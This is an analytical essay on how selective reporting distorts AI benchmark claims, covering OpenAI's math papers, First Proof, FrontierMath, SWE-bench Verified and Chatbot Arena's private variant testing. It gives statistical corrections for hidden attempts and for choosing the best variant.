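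The error rate in the papers people choose to read could be higher or lower than the rate across all 722. Famous problems attract readers, and OpenAI may have taken more care over those papers, which would lower the rate. Readers may also start with papers that look suspicious, which would raise it. Reports differ on who found the first errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts. If the audit found them, outsiders would need to know which papers it covered to estimate an error rate.

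Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, interprets the low error count more favourably. He argues that the model's own checking must be fairly good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake in OpenAI's work and would otherwise have found more. This argument is reasonable for the famous results, which have had motivated readers since October, but weaker for an obscure 150-page paper that perhaps a dozen people could follow. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he expected more errors to turn up.

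### How often the model succeeds

Dividing the 372 families of published results by the 4,000 problems gives 9.3%, but this is not a reliable success rate because some families cover more than one problem. For example, one contains results on both the symmetric and the general form of the Mahler conjecture, which concerns the volumes of convex shapes. Another contains nine closely related manuscripts on computation in fluid flows. Without a list that links each problem to its outcome, a reader can't tell how many problems the families cover.

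The figure also includes partial successes. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. Counting only the full solutions leaves about 234, or 5.9% of 4,000. Any that turn out to be wrong would lower the rate further.

The significance threshold has the opposite effect, because the 372 leave out any solution that OpenAI thought too minor to publish. The work on the zeta function and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture also did not follow the standard procedure, so they are weak evidence of what the model does with three hours' worth of computing.

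The choice of problems is harder to correct for. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, citing *The New York Times*, reports that OpenAI built new test sets of unsolved research problems after its models had mastered olympiad questions. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suspected the model had posed these questions itself, and OpenAI did not answer when the magazine asked about this. A model that proposes its own problems may favour ones it already has a way to solve, which would make its success rate higher than on problems mathematicians bring to it. A fixed list of problems set by outsiders would avoid this.

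Leech and colleagues compare the roughly 9% rate with the 45% that OpenAI gave in an earlier announcement. If the 45% referred to the "more than 100" problems solved as of September, the model had tried about 220 by then. The rate could have fallen without the model getting worse, because OpenAI may have added harder problems, allowed less computing for each, or counted solutions differently. But someone who had taken 45% as the model's general success rate would have expected about 1,800 solutions from the 4,000 problems.

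### Whether OpenAI should publish the failures

Infobae reports that Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model could not solve, which the company says number in the thousands, and that he regards this as part of open science. His request goes further than AGMAI's earlier one, which was for the number of failures and an account of how the lab chose the problems. A list would let mathematicians see whether the model does well in some fields and badly in others, and whether the problems it failed to solve are harder than the ones it solved or just different. They could also test later models on the same problems.

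Others think the success rate matters much less than the solutions. Mowshowitz calls the release a huge deal and notes that OpenAI was trying far less hard than it could have. Michael Douglas of Harvard University said it began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. A correct answer to a question that experts could not settle for decades is just as useful if the model failed on ten others, because a failed attempt at one theorem is no evidence against the proof of another. Antidepressant trials are different because each one is a noisy measurement of the same drug, so leaving out the unfavorable ones changes the estimate.

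Some critics want more data, but the Association for Human Mathematics, a US organisation whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, objects to the release as a whole. According to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, it rejects the claim that the release advances the subject and wants mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Its objection concerns the place of human understanding in mathematics, so a complete list of failures would not answer it.

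The defenders are right that the failures have no bearing on the correctness of machine-checked results whose statements match the papers. But the failures do affect how much computing it would take to get more results. If unsuccessful attempts took as much computing as successful ones, each published family required about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, not three. Anyone who wants to predict whether the model will solve a new problem also needs to know which kinds of problem it has failed on.

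For the other results, the failures are also evidence about correctness. OpenAI could help readers estimate how often its checks pass a wrong proof by publishing the failures, including any apparent solutions its checks rejected, and explaining how it recognised them. Townsend instead suggested announcing the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Readers could then have relied on that batch without knowing how many attempts had failed.

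## Who chooses the test items: First Proof, FrontierMath and SWE-bench

OpenAI chose the problems behind its October manuscripts and also decided which answers readers would see. In an outside test, someone else can choose the problems while the company still decides which answers to show. Even if it has never seen the questions, it can try each one many times and submit its best attempt, or submit nothing if every attempt fails.

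### The February round of First Proof

First Proof is a test of AI on real research questions, created by eleven mathematicians. In February 2026, they published ten questions from their own unfinished papers (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They had already solved each one, with a proof of about five pages or less, and had not put the proofs online. They posted encrypted answers with the questions, which in effect committed them to those answers, and released the readable versions about a week later, on 13 February.

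No AI company had any say in First Proof's ten questions, but they were not a random sample of research mathematics. The organisers tested about 20 candidate questions on AI models before choosing ten, took at most one from each team member, and needed questions with short proofs. They said ten questions were too few for a benchmark. The answers were meant to be secret, but a brief sketch of the proof for the first question had been on its author's homepage for some time, and ChatGPT found it and cited it as though it were a full proof.

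On 4 and 5 February the organisers gave the questions to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, using one prompt that allowed web searches and another that discouraged them. Only answers to questions 9 and 10 were correct. That count uses the best of several runs, and other runs on question 9 wrongly concluded that there was no solution. The best answer to question 10 was faster than the human method, but its main idea was already in an older paper. One failed answer to question 5 cited a paper that does not exist.

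OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten questions and posted all ten attempts at midnight Pacific time at the end of 13 February. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying at least six (2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) were probably correct. The company withdrew its claim about question 2 after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) puts the count at five or more, with others still under review. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that five appeared correct.

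OpenAI published an attempt at each of the ten problems, so it could not hide the ones it had failed. But it still chose which attempts to show, and says that for some problems people selected the best of a few. Staff also sometimes suggested retrying a strategy that had looked promising, and asked the model to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented on it. If a model solves a problem in 30% of attempts and the people choosing can recognise a correct proof, three independent attempts raise its chance of success to 66%. The mistake over question 2 shows that the people choosing could not always recognise a correct proof.

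OpenAI was also still training the model during the week. According to its researcher James Lee, the model could solve questions 9 and 10 at the start, and solved question 6 and then question 4 as training continued. The five successes therefore came from several versions of the model. Pachocki conceded that the method "leaves a lot to be desired".

First Proof did not grade the submissions, and Nature notes that nobody could independently confirm that the AI systems had worked without human help. The Sociable reports that the rules forbade people from contributing mathematical ideas, but the organisers relied on participants to comply.

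### Later rounds, run by the organisers

First Proof changed the procedure for its second round, in June 2026, and kept most of the changes for a third in October.

| Choice | February | June and October |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | First Proof | First Proof |
| Systems allowed | Any, including unreleased ones | Only those built on publicly available models |
| Who ran the systems | Participants | First Proof |
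| Attempts | As many as participants liked | One run per system, within 24 hours |
| Human help during the run | Unknown | None |
| Grading | Informal discussion | About 30 experts, who did not know which system had written an answer |

Because of the ban on unreleased models, the organisers turned down offers to test the most advanced internal ones, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. The results therefore describe only publicly available models, which may be weaker than the best in existence.

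*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports on four systems. Three were harnesses, programs that call AI models many times and combine the results. An answer passed if referees found it essentially flawless or needing only minor revisions. ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, had passing answers to six of the ten problems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a harness from UCLA had five each, and a Princeton harness had one. The overall figure of seven out of ten counts every problem that at least one system solved, so it exceeds any single system's score.

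ProofCouncil might have solved seven problems by itself. It returned nothing for problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept producing errors. The organisers thought it would probably have solved that problem too, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, its main model, did. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* therefore gave ProofCouncil's result as "six or seven".

In the third round, ProofCouncil answered nine of ten new problems correctly and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered seven, according to First Proof (2026). *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the other scores. MerLean, an academic harness, got four, Anthropic's Siege got three, and Humanize, built on the downloadable model Kimi K3, got none. With only ten problems, these scores are rough. Even if the problems had been drawn at random, the 95% confidence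 interval for the true success rate would be 56% to nearly 100% for ProofCouncil and 35% to 93% for GPT-6 Astra.

The third round also disclosed when systems gave no answer. A wrong answer could score as low as −1, a correct one could score up to 1, and no answer scored 0. If −1 and 1 were the only possible scores for a submitted answer, submitting would raise the expected score only when the answer was more likely right than wrong. Siege declined five problems and got three of the other five right. A reader who saw only the submitted answers would put its success rate at 60%, but the published record shows that it solved three of ten problems.

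A harness can still make many attempts and pick one without human help. But First Proof publishes the logs and costs, so readers can see how much the extra attempts achieved. In October, ProofCouncil got two more correct answers than GPT-6 Astra but spent about 50 times as much ($1,888, compared with $36).

A company that expects a poor score may also still decide not to enter, and readers cannot tell this apart from a lack of interest. The rule about public models limits the problem, because other teams can enter a company's models without its help. Google did not enter the June round, but Princeton's harness ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

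The way First Proof chose its problems may have put that harness at a disadvantage. Before the June round, the authors tried their problems on several public models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, and none of these models solved any of the ten that First Proof kept. The other three systems relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, which the organisers had not used for screening because OpenAI did not offer it on terms that barred the company from storing the questions. Screening out problems that Gemini could solve would lower the score of a Gemini-based system more than the others'. Technical faults also disrupted Princeton's run, so screening may explain only part of its low score.

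### Unseen attempts at the 2025 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, shows how much the choice of attempts can matter even when nobody disputes the questions. An independent jury sets six new problems each year. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. The contest's coordinators graded Google's answers, while OpenAI hired former medallists to grade its model's answers.

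On the day of OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao described on social media how a human team could improve its results by changing the format. The team leader could give students several days, let them work together, or collect six solutions to each problem and submit only the best. If none was good enough, the leader could withdraw without anyone knowing the team had taken part. Tao warned that students who would not win a bronze medal under the normal rules might win gold this way. He saw little basis for comparing AI systems with each other or with students unless someone other than the entrants had chosen the test method.

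Suppose a system solves each of five problems in 40% of attempts and never solves the sixth. With one attempt at each, it would solve all five about 1% of the time. If somebody picked the best of ten attempts at each problem and always recognised a correct one, it would solve all five 97% of the time. Readers would see the same score of 35 either way.

Selection works less well when the system must choose among its own answers and can't recognise its mistakes. MathArena, a project that tests AI models on new competition problems, gave public models 32 attempts at each 2025 Olympiad problem and had each model choose its own best answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 13 of 42 points. OpenAI's and Google's models clearly had abilities that the public models of that month did not gain from extra attempts alone.

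Silent withdrawal has a different effect, because it hides failures. If 20 groups each had a 10% chance of a gold-medal score and only the successful ones announced their results, the chance of at least one announcement would be 88%. The announcement would be true and the published solutions correct, but anyone who concluded that the group's system usually reaches gold would be badly wrong. The remedy, as with clinical trials, is to have entrants register before they see the problems.

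### FrontierMath: testing whether access mattered

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished math problems made by the research group Epoch AI with funding from OpenAI. Each answer is a number or a formula, so a computer can grade it. In January 2025, Epoch AI explained that OpenAI owned the 300 core problems and could see most of the solutions, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to about 50. OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train its models on the material. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

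The arrangement drew criticism partly because OpenAI had reported in December 2024 that its model o3 scored over 25%, when no other model had passed 2%. Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. The gap does not show that OpenAI had misused its access, because the released model differed from the one in the announcement, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the two tests used different versions of the problem set.

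Held-out items allow a more direct test. If a developer's access to questions and solutions has raised its model's score, the model should do better on the shared part than on the part that the developer has not seen. Epoch AI could make this comparison in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest section:

| Part of Tier 4 | Problems | Solved by GPT-5.2 Pro | Share |
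|---|---|---|---|
| Shared with OpenAI | 28 | 5 | 18% |
| Held out | 20 | 10 | 50% |

The model did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen, the opposite of what we would expect if access had helped. But if the 20 held-out problems had been a random draw from the 48 and access made no difference, they would have included ten or more of the 15 solved problems only about one time in 50. The held-out problems may have been easier, which could hide a real benefit of access.

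Results from other companies' models would help separate the two effects. Suppose models from companies without access to either part average 20% on the shared problems and 35% on the held-out ones, which makes the shared problems about 15 points harder. If OpenAI's model scored 35% on both parts, access would be a likely explanation for why it didn't score 15 points lower on the shared problems.

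Small held-out sets can detect only large effects. For a model that solves about 30% of the problems, chance alone often produces gaps of up to 26 points between groups of 28 and 20 problems. With 250 shared problems and 50 held-out ones, that figure is about 14 points. Comparing scores on the two sets would also miss any advantage that raises both. For instance, a developer who has studied the 250 shared problems knows what kind of mathematics the test covers, and could train a model on similar material without using the actual questions.

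Held-out questions also become less secret with use, because testing a company's model usually means sending the questions to the company's servers. When the First Proof organisers tried out their February questions, they turned off data sharing but noted that Google would still keep the text for three days and OpenAI for 30 days. First Proof avoids repeated exposure by using each set of questions only once, so every round needs ten new questions and about 30 referees.

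### SWE-bench Verified: 477 tasks out of 500

SWE-bench Verified tests whether an AI model can fix reported problems in real open-source software. It has 500 public tasks, which OpenAI helped select in 2024, and grades each fix by running the project's own tests. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on 477 of the tasks. OpenAI said it could not run the other 23 reliably on its own computers.

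Since the number of missing tasks is known, anyone can calculate how much they could matter. A score of 74.9% on 477 tasks is equivalent to about 357 solved. If GPT-5 would have failed all 23 missing tasks, its score on the full set would be 357.3/500, or 71.5%. If it would have solved all of them, the score would be 380.3/500, or 76.1%. (No whole number of tasks out of 477 gives 74.9%, so the figure is probably an average over several runs.)

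The 4.6-point range was wider than the gap between the leading models. Anthropic had just reported 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 on all 500 tasks. GPT-5 would have needed to solve at least 16 of the 23 omitted tasks to stay ahead. At its average rate it would have solved about 17, so the omission made the order of the two models uncertain but gave no strong reason to reverse it.

OpenAI's reason is believable because it had already left out 23 tasks from its GPT-4.1 results four months earlier. It said then that the model's score of 54.6% would fall to 52.1% if the missing tasks counted as failures. A company that chooses which tasks to omit before testing a new model has less room to improve the score than one that drops tasks after seeing which ones the model failed.

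The benchmark had larger problems than the missing tasks. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. It had examined 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59%. Some tests rejected fixes that worked. OpenAI chose these tasks because o3 struggled with them, so the 59% rate does not apply to all 500 tasks. Even so, at least 81 or so of the 500, about 16%, were faulty. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory, which is a risk with any test whose answers are public.

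### Results over a fixed public list

Tao has complained that people announce AI's successes in mathematics but not its failures. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) calls the result "a numerator without a denominator". A fixed public list supplies the denominator if someone attempts every item and reports every outcome. Readers can then find the failures by removing the successes from the list, which they could not do with OpenAI's October release.

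Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, a system that searches for machine-checked proofs, attempted all 353 statements of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that volunteers and others had added to a public Lean library. It resolved nine, or 2.5%. DeepMind maintains the library, but it ran the system on all the statements, so it could not select only the problems that turned out to be solvable.

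The 2.5% is a success rate for formal statements, some of which are parts or variants of the same problem. Adamczewski and Bloom traced the nine successes to seven problems. AlphaProof Nexus fully settled four of these. Whether it settled a fifth depends on how one reads the word "density", and the last two remain open because it proved only some parts or a variant. A list needs a clear definition of success as well as a fixed length. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) makes this point about another study, which counted 13 successes among 700 Erdős problems. Some of the 13 were solutions the AI had found in existing papers, and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

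DeepMind also published a list of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a reference work on patterns of whole numbers. The list was public, so Adamczewski (2026) could run other companies' models on it in *OEIS Open*. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147, more than three times as many as AlphaProof Nexus. A second proof checker accepted only 144, mainly because five of the formal statements were defective.

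| List | System | Resolved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 Erdős statements | AlphaProof Nexus | 9 | 2.5% |
| 492 sequence conjectures | AlphaProof Nexus | 44 | 9% |
| 492 sequence conjectures | Claude Opus 4.8 | 147 | 30% |
| Random 100 of the 492 | Claude Fable 5 | 44 | 44% |
| 68 hard Erdős conjectures | Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 68 hard Erdős conjectures | GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 3% |

The random 100 come close to textbook independent sampling. Epoch AI, where Adamczewski works, drew them from a list that already existed, and a computer checked every proof, so Adamczewski could estimate how Claude Fable 5 would do on the full 492. On the same budget of $200 each, it would resolve about 216, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 40 either way.

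That estimate does not apply to other lists. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures for their interest and difficulty, and Claude Fable 5 resolved none of them, even with $300 for each. The sequence conjectures were much easier. Google's Gemini model had picked them from a pool of 2,649, following instructions to avoid famous problems and prefer ones suited to automated proof. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, had proposed 37% of them, and most of the sequence conjectures had probably received little attention.

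Even when the list of test items is fixed, the producer can choose how many attempts to make. GPT-6 Astra's score of two out of 68 comes from one attempt at each conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom then made many more attempts, some with larger budgets, and the total rose to five. They reported the five separately from the benchmark score and disclosed that the single attempts cost about $20,000, while all attempts together cost over $220,000. They also left a third success out of the main score because it cost $405, over the $300 limit. If they had published only the best outcome for each conjecture, the success rate would have appeared to be 7% instead of 3%.

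A random sample of newly published conjectures would be better evidence about everyday research than a list chosen for being hard or easy. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 recent mathematics papers at random, then one conjecture from each. OpenAI's models proposed answers to 125 of the conjectures: 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. An AI reviewer accepted 84% of these answers, or about 105.

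The sampling is sound, but the grading is much weaker than a Lean check. Each reviewer was a fresh copy of the model that had written the answer, so it may have had the same blind spots, and no expert confirmed the results. Some counterexamples also worked only because the conjecture left out a condition that whoever posed it probably took for granted. One used the trivial group, which has a single element. Such an answer can refute a conjecture as written but leave the intended question open. The share of research questions that the models settled could therefore be well below the 52% that passed review.

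## Chatbot Arena: many private variants, one published score

FrontierMath and SWE-bench use fixed lists of questions, and a company may have seen some of them or left some out. On Chatbot Arena, visitors write the questions and judge the answers, so no company can pick easy questions or skip hard ones. But a company can privately enter many versions of a model and publish only the score of the best one.

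### From votes to a rating

The Arena is a website where anyone can compare AI models for free. It opened in May 2023 under a research group called LMSYS, later became LMArena, and is now called Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how it works. A visitor types a prompt, and the website shows answers from two models it has chosen, labelled A and B. The visitor votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and only then learns the models' names.

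A model's share of wins would be a poor rating, because it depends on which opponents the model happened to meet. The Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model i a strength β_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i)).

A program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely and multiplies them by 400/ln 10, or about 174, to turn them into points. The expected win rate depends only on the difference in points. A model 100 points ahead of another should win 64% of their contests, and one 400 points ahead should win 91%. The formula also covers pairs of models that voters have never compared directly. If A is 100 points ahead of B, and B is 100 ahead of C, A should beat C 76% of the time.

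In *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), Bakshi, Bose and colleagues analysed 1.8 million votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the formula predicts. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

A score based on n votes against equally strong opponents has a standard error of about 347/√n points, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

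Blind voting stops visitors from favouring a famous name, and the website chooses the pairings, so companies can't pick weak opponents. These precautions make each variant's score fairer, but they don't stop a company from testing 27 private variants and publishing only the highest score.

### The variants before Llama 4

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. The Arena's public data left out private tests, so the researchers also ran 5,864 comparisons on the website between January and March 2025. In most of these comparisons, they asked the models what they were and who had trained them. The Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, so these questions did not distort the scores.

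Judging by the models' answers about who made them, 27 of the private models came from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Meta's appeared shortly before it released Llama 4 in April. The researchers found another 16 Meta models on the Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks, and 14 private models that they could not trace to anyone. Models sometimes misidentify their maker, but the Arena's operators confirmed that they had helped Meta test Llama 4 before its release and had helped many other companies with pre-release testing, according to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

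One of the Llama 4 models, Maverick, went straight to second place on the leaderboard. Users were puzzled, because it did not seem better to them than models ranked below it. The entry turned out to be an experimental version that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters and that differed from the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer. It also promised to test the public version.

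Singh and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate how much a company gains by choosing among variants. They report a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in their summary, but about 50 points for 20 variants in their detailed account. The result depends on how widely they assume the variants' scores vary. A gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires one of about 27.

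They also ran two live tests with Cohere's own models:

| Models entered | Scores | Other models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1052 and 1069 | 4 |
| Two slightly different versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 1059 and 1097 | 9 |

The 17-point gap between identical copies can only be luck, and it is not surprising. The 95% margins of error were about 21 points either way, so two identical models would differ by 12 points on average. The 38-point gap in the second test is better evidence of a real difference, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time.

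### How much of the gain is luck

Suppose that a company enters k equally good variants. Each one's score is the true value μ plus random error, which is roughly normal with standard error σ. The highest score is then

μ + σ · max(Z₁, ..., Z_k),

where the Zs are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. As with the best of several trial results, the largest draw is at most x with probability Φ(x)^k, where Φ(x) is the chance for one draw. Its average, which we can call e_k, is therefore

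e_k = ∫ x · k · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(k−1) dx,

where φ is the normal density. This gives 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. So the best of 27 equally good variants will, on average, score two standard errors above its true value. With 3,000 votes for each variant, that is about 13 points. With 1,000 votes, the minimum under the Arena's current rules, it is about 22.

A model with a true lead of thirteen points would win only 52% of its contests, but thirteen points can move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard, as the test with identical copies showed. Publishing only the best score also makes the margin of error misleading. A 95% interval should lie entirely above the true value only 2.5% of the time, but for the best of 27 equally good variants this happens about half the time (1 − 0.975^27 = 50%).

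Real variants differ in quality. Singh and colleagues give an example in which the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 3,000 votes each, measurement error raises the standard deviation of the measured scores to √(20² + 6.3²), or about 21 points, and the winner leads the average variant by about 21 · e_k. For normal distributions, the share of this lead due to luck is the error variance divided by the total variance, here 40/440, or 9%.

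| Variants tested | Gain if all are equally good (all luck) | Gain if true scores vary by 20 points | Part of that gain due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 12 points | 1 point |
| 10 | 10 points | 32 points | 3 points |
| 27 | 13 points | 42 points | 4 points |
| 50 | 14 points | 47 points | 4 points |

The company gains much more when its variants differ, but most of that gain is real, in that new voters would also prefer the winner. Singh and colleagues call the whole gain a bias and point out that it remains however many votes come in. They are right if the score is meant to describe the company's typical variant. If the company releases the winning variant, only the amount in the last column is an error in that model's score.

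These figures assume that each variant's luck is independent of the others'. When variants share some luck, choosing among them gains less. For example, if 27 students sit an exam that happens to suit their class, all their marks go up, and picking the top student gains nothing from that shared luck. If the errors of any two variants have correlation ρ, the gain from luck shrinks to σ · √(1 − ρ) · e_k. For 27 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each, the gain falls from 13 points to 9 if ρ is 0.5, and to 4 if ρ is 0.9.

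When variants are tested on a fixed list of questions, they share much of the chance error in their scores because they all answer the same questions. On the Arena, different voters judge each variant on different prompts, so the chance errors are almost entirely independent.

Selecting the best of several tries raises the score more when measurement is less precise. Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses a sample of 4,676 Arena contests to estimate the gain from 27 tries at 56, 45 or 32 points, depending on how the evaluation was set up. These figures are high partly because the sample contained few votes per model. The median model on the live leaderboard has 3,464 votes at launch, for which the simple formula gives a gain of 12 points.

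### Correcting for an unknown number of tries

Readers usually see only the published score, not how many variants the company tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) work out how many undisclosed variants a company could have tried before its published lead would stop being convincing.

They start from the claim that at least one of the company's variants is truly better than a particular rival, and test it against the possibility that none is. The most misleading case is the one in which all k variants are exactly as good as the rival, because this gives the company the most chances of a lucky lead. Let each score have a standard error of 1, let ρ be the correlation between the errors of two variants, and let r be the correlation between a variant's error and the rival's. The chance that the best variant leads the rival by more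 than m is then

E[1 − Φ((m − G) / √(1 − ρ))^k].

G is the luck that affects every variant's lead equally, including the rival's luck. It has mean zero and variance 1 + ρ − 2r. For a given G, one variant's lead stays below m with probability Φ((m − G)/√(1 − ρ)), and E denotes the average over G.

A reader can accept the claim by the usual standard if this chance is below 5%. The table shows how large the lead must be when r is 0.5, in standard errors of the difference between the two scores.

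| Assumption about hidden tries | Lead required | Equivalent number of independent tries |
|---|---|---|
| Only one variant | 1.64 | 1 |
| 27 variants, correlation at least 0.86 | 2.31 | 5 |
| 27 variants, correlation at least 0.71 | 2.54 | 9 |
| 27 variants, correlation at least 0.56 | 2.68 | 14 |
| 27 variants, correlation at least 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| 27 variants, any correlation | 2.90 | 27 |

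The last row uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tries and is valid whatever the correlation. The other rows require less evidence, but the reader has to assume a minimum correlation between variants that nobody outside the company has seen. Because the verdict depends on that assumption, Yang and Chen plot the largest number of tries a claim can survive against the assumed correlation.

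Even with full access to the variants, it is not obvious which correlation to use. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, which has 1,319 school mathematics problems. Across all the questions, the correlation between versions was about 0.90. But a leaderboard that weights the two tests equally gets 91% of its random error from GSM8K, because that test has far fewer questions. The versions agreed less often on the mathematics problems, so the correlation between their leaderboard scores was only 0.46. When Yang and Chen treated MMLU's 57 subjects as the random sample, instead of its individual questions, the correlation between leaderboard scores rose to 0.92.

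They then checked 394 claims on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a different site that ranked downloadable models by their average score on six benchmarks. Each claim was that a model was better than the next model below it from another provider. Only three passed the test for a single try, and the median lead was 0.17 standard errors, about a tenth of what the test required. The other 391 lacked statistical support even if every provider had tried only one variant.

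This result means that hidden tries matter only for the few leads large enough to be convincing in the first place. It doesn't mean that the whole ranking was noise, because neighbours on a crowded leaderboard are the hardest models to tell apart. The top model's lead was 2.61 standard errors. If the correlation was at least 0.56, that lead could survive up to 17 tries by the basic calculation, but only eight after allowing for uncertainty in the estimated standard error and correlation with the rival. To survive 27 tries, it would need a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 with the same allowance. On a newer version of the leaderboard, a lead of 3.01 standard errors passed every version of the test with 27 tries and a correlation of at least 0.56.

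Yang and Chen also looked at 135,632 public votes from the Arena. The errors of models from the same company were almost uncorrelated, so the correction for picking the best variant should be near its maximum. First place led second by 2.47 standard errors, which is enough if the company tested only one variant but not if it tested 27. The experimental Llama 4 model was in the top ten, but only one standard error ahead of the next model.

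The method assumes that a company fixed its set of variants before seeing any results, so its guarantee doesn't cover a company that uses the votes on its first variants to design the next ones. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask companies for the number of variants and a record of when they fixed the set.

### The operators' reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena argues that the effect of private testing is small and temporary. It says the 100-point figure came from an arbitrary choice of variance in the simulation and had nothing to do with the Arena. It estimates the bias at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, so a larger gain would have to come from a better model. It also says the bias shrinks to zero as new users vote on the released model.

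They also defend the practice itself. A company about to release a model must often choose among several candidates, and Singh and colleagues agree that this is very common. The company can sensibly base its choice on the votes of thousands of people who don't know which model they are judging, and users benefit if it releases the variant they like best. The operators think a good benchmark should help companies find their best model.

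The two sides give similar estimates of how much luck alone can raise the published score. Singh and colleagues estimate about 18 points for 50 identical variants, but their approximation is too high for so few variants. The exact formula gives 14, not far from the operators' 11. The operators are also right that a much larger gain requires variants that voters really prefer.

New votes remove the luck more slowly if the Arena combines them with the old ones. If a variant won after 3,000 test votes and luck had added 13 points to its score, about 8 of those points would remain after 2,000 new votes, and about 1 after 27,000 new votes. If the Arena counted only votes cast after the company chose the variant, the bias would disappear at once, but the score would be less precise until enough votes came in.

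New votes correct the score only if people are voting on the model the company released. The experimental version of Maverick was not the version people could download, so extra votes on it, however many, would not have measured the one users had.

New votes also don't measure whether a model that pleases Arena voters is better at anything else. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data. The version with the most data won 49.9% of its contests against a Llama model on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts, compared with 23.5% for the version with none. Its accuracy on MMLU was slightly lower, 65.9% compared with 66.5%. The operators object that an AI judge, not human voters, scored Arena-Hard, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the live site. This is a fair reason to doubt the size of the effect, but the experiment still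 suggests that a company can improve its results on Arena-style questions without making its model more knowledgeable.

The sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some providers knew they could test several variants. The operators reply that their policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit as many variants as the system had room for, and that they tested nine private models for Cohere itself in 2025. But they also promised to state explicitly in a future policy that everyone may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy did not make this clear.

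### What changed, and what companies can still hide

Singh and colleagues asked the Arena to publish the score of every variant, with no option to withdraw it, and to limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. The operators did neither, but promised in their reply that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, they would mark its model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

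The policy that LMArena (2025) published in September extended the label, now "preliminary", to every model tested privately before release, however many variants the company tried. The label stays until the model has "enough" new votes, but the policy no longer gives a number. The policy also allows all providers to test multiple variants.

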